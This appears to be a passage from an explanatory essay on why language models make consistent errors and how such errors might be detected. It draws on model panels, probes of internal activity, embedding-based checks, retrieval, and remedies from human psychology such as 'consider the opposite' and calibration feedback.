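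Liu explains the difference with a formula for how often all the models on a panel will give the same wrong answer. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and half their wrong answers are the same popular mistake. If their errors are independent, all three will make that mistake on 0.2³ × 0.5³ = 0.1% of questions. With an error correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.1%, because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. In mathematics, a wrong answer can be almost any number, so models tend to give different ones. Liu's panel never agreed on a wrong answer in two sets of 30 competition problems, and did so on 0.4% to 4.0% of the problems in three larger mathematics sets. On a broad multiple-choice test, it agreed on a wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions.

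A second model is therefore most useful for questions with one right answer and many possible wrong ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, the questions had free-form answers, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's unvarying errors. This doesn't contradict the 60% in Kim, Garg and colleagues' study, because that figure covers only questions that both models got wrong.

### Witnesses who have talked

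Police interview witnesses separately because their agreement is weaker evidence once they have talked to each other. In a 2003 study, Gabbert, Memon and Allan had pairs of people watch the same event filmed from different angles, so that each person saw details the other could not. After the pairs discussed the event, most participants reported at least one detail they could have learned only from their partner.

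Models from different companies usually haven't exchanged answers, but their answers aren't independent, because the models have learned from much of the same text. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are also closely correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between them, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier research used different questions. If an error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, a surprising outcome also raises the correlation by making every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

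Some systems also let models discuss a question, as witnesses might. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small models that discussed factual claims, and found that some groups became confident and unanimous about false claims. Which models could talk to each other had little effect on the group's final view.

In Wang and colleagues' medical system, the model sees its earlier answers and new documents after each round of disagreement. Answers that were unanimous from the start were wrong 13.4% of the time, while those that became unanimous only in the fourth round were wrong 58.2% of the time. Someone who saw only the final vote couldn't tell the two groups apart. The discussion may not have caused the later errors, since hard questions take longer to settle. But the model also had instructions to move towards agreement, so it could reach a consensus without finding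 a good reason for one.

### Reading the model's internal state

Right and wrong answers that look the same might still come from different activity inside the model. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from this activity, using answers they have already marked right or wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

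Barack Obama's name, for example, often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but can also make it say he was born there. For an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, the model has no strong association and picks a city almost regardless of the name.

To separate errors associated with the name from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence. They classed an error as associated if this changed Llama 3 8B's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. Probes and similar methods detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated ones with only 0.48 to 0.69. When trained to refuse, the model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated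 ones.

Sorting the errors by how much they depend on the subject's name partly guarantees that associated errors will resemble correct answers. But Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the network, which makes the result more convincing. The result also fits the finding that a familiar name switched off Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. Associated errors made up about 29% of Llama's errors on the best-known subjects and about 1% on the most obscure, so a probe may work worst on the people and places that users ask about most.

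*Too Consistent to Detect* reports better results for probes. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question scored 0.75 to 0.86 on errors that didn't vary. That was well above semantic entropy, but below the 0.86 to 0.96 the probes scored on errors that varied. The scores on unvarying errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the researchers added a probe of a second model's activity as it read the first model's answer. The method needs labelled examples and access to the internals of both models, so most users can't apply it to a commercial chatbot.

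### False answers that look like true ones

The checks that take the least compute need only the question and one answer. They turn both into embeddings and flag answers whose embeddings are unusually placed relative to the question's. This works if false answers use different words from true ones. They often do in test sets, because researchers usually create the false answers by telling a model to make something up.

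Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, instead had a person confabulate. A non-expert answered 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming from memory. Marín then measured how often the true answer's embedding was closer to the question than the false answer's, which would happen half the time by chance. The rate was 69% to 78% with four embedding models, compared with 88% to 97% on a standard test set with falsehoods written by ChatGPT.

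The made-up answers were hardest to detect in subjects where answers follow a template. For example, a confabulator may say that the database command GROUP BY splits a query between several computers, when it actually combines rows that share a value. The false description uses the same technical vocabulary and sentence structure as a true one. The detection rate in such subjects was 56.9%, little better than chance. It was 87.8% in subjects where a wrong explanation tends to bring in words from other topics, as when someone describes the gene-editing tool CRISPR in terms of protein folding.

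A score based on similarity to the question did even worse on popular misconceptions. Its AUROC on the TruthfulQA questions was 0.365, which means that the false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones. "Sydney" fits a question about Australia's capital as well as "Canberra" does, and nothing in the embedding indicates which is correct.

All 212 answers came from one person, and another writer might confabulate differently. The test was also easier than real use, because it compared each false answer with a true answer to the same question, which a detector in real use wouldn't have. Answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up for the same questions gave similar detection rates, 73% to 76%. By this measure, a person's inventions and a model's are about equally hard to spot, but this similarity between the texts doesn't show how either arose.

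### Looking the answer up

In retrieval, software searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. This can correct an error that a model makes every time, because the documents supply information that the model's parameters lack, such as the name of a new prime minister. Citations also let a reader check the answer without trusting the model.

But retrieval also adds errors. The documents may be false, as the papers on bixonimania were. A model can misread a correct document, or cite a real one that doesn't support the claim. It can also ignore the document and answer from its parameters. Marín tried to detect this last error by measuring whether an answer's embedding was closer to the document or to the question, and got an average AUROC of 0.805. That figure comes from the test set of falsehoods that ChatGPT was asked to write, so the method probably does worse in ordinary use.

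Retrieved text can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B search for evidence against its own unanimous answers, then answer eight more times with that evidence in view. Across three medical tests, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Wrong answers were more likely to change, but there were far fewer of them. With neutral instructions, the rates on the main exam were 12.0% and 3.6%. At those rates, the model would abandon about 12 of 100 wrong answers and 23 of 646 right ones.

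When a model changes its answer, the change is more useful as a warning than as a correction. The system combined this warning with the check on the model's reasons and abstained on the most doubtful cases. It answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0% instead of 13.4%. The tests used small models and multiple-choice exams, and the threshold for abstaining has to be reset for each new kind of question.

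### Remedies that work on people

In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a remedy for confirmation bias on supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Everyone read one study that supported their view and one that contradicted it. People told to be as objective and unbiased as possible still rated the supportive study more highly. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. This instruction, known as "consider the opposite", largely corrected the bias. Participants were evidently willing to be fair but needed a prompt to think of the alternative.

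Similar instructions have had mixed results with models. Besides supplying counter-evidence, Wang and colleagues tried simply telling the model to play devil's advocate and letting it revise its answer. The majority did not change on any of the 746 questions. But in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, telling models to try the opposite helped them find the hidden rule.

The number game let the models collect new evidence, whereas the devil's advocate could use only what the model already held. Lord, Lepper and Preston's participants were given both studies, so neither experiment on models closely replicates theirs. The number game suggests that people and models fail at a similar step, because both propose too few tests that could prove them wrong, but it doesn't show why they do so.

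When Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997) explained the word-list illusion to participants before showing them the lists, participants accepted fewer of the missing words, though still many. In later experiments, warnings given after the lists helped much less, which suggests that people use a warning while studying, for example by working out the missing word and noting that it is absent. A model with the list in its prompt can reread it at any time, so the warning's timing should matter less. If timing mattered as much for a model that had learned the lists in training as it does for people, that would be better evidence of a shared cause than finding that warnings reduce errors in both.

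Quick feedback improves calibration. In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer questions in long sessions and, after each session, showed them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Most of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Training can give a model similar feedback by scoring its stated confidence. One such score penalizes the model by the square of the difference between its confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%, so training favors the accurate figure.

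Feedback can reduce overconfidence in both people and language models, but this is weak evidence that their overconfidence has a shared cause. Like the penalties examiners use for wrong answers, feedback should improve almost any system that can adjust its confidence in response to a score, whatever caused the overconfidence.
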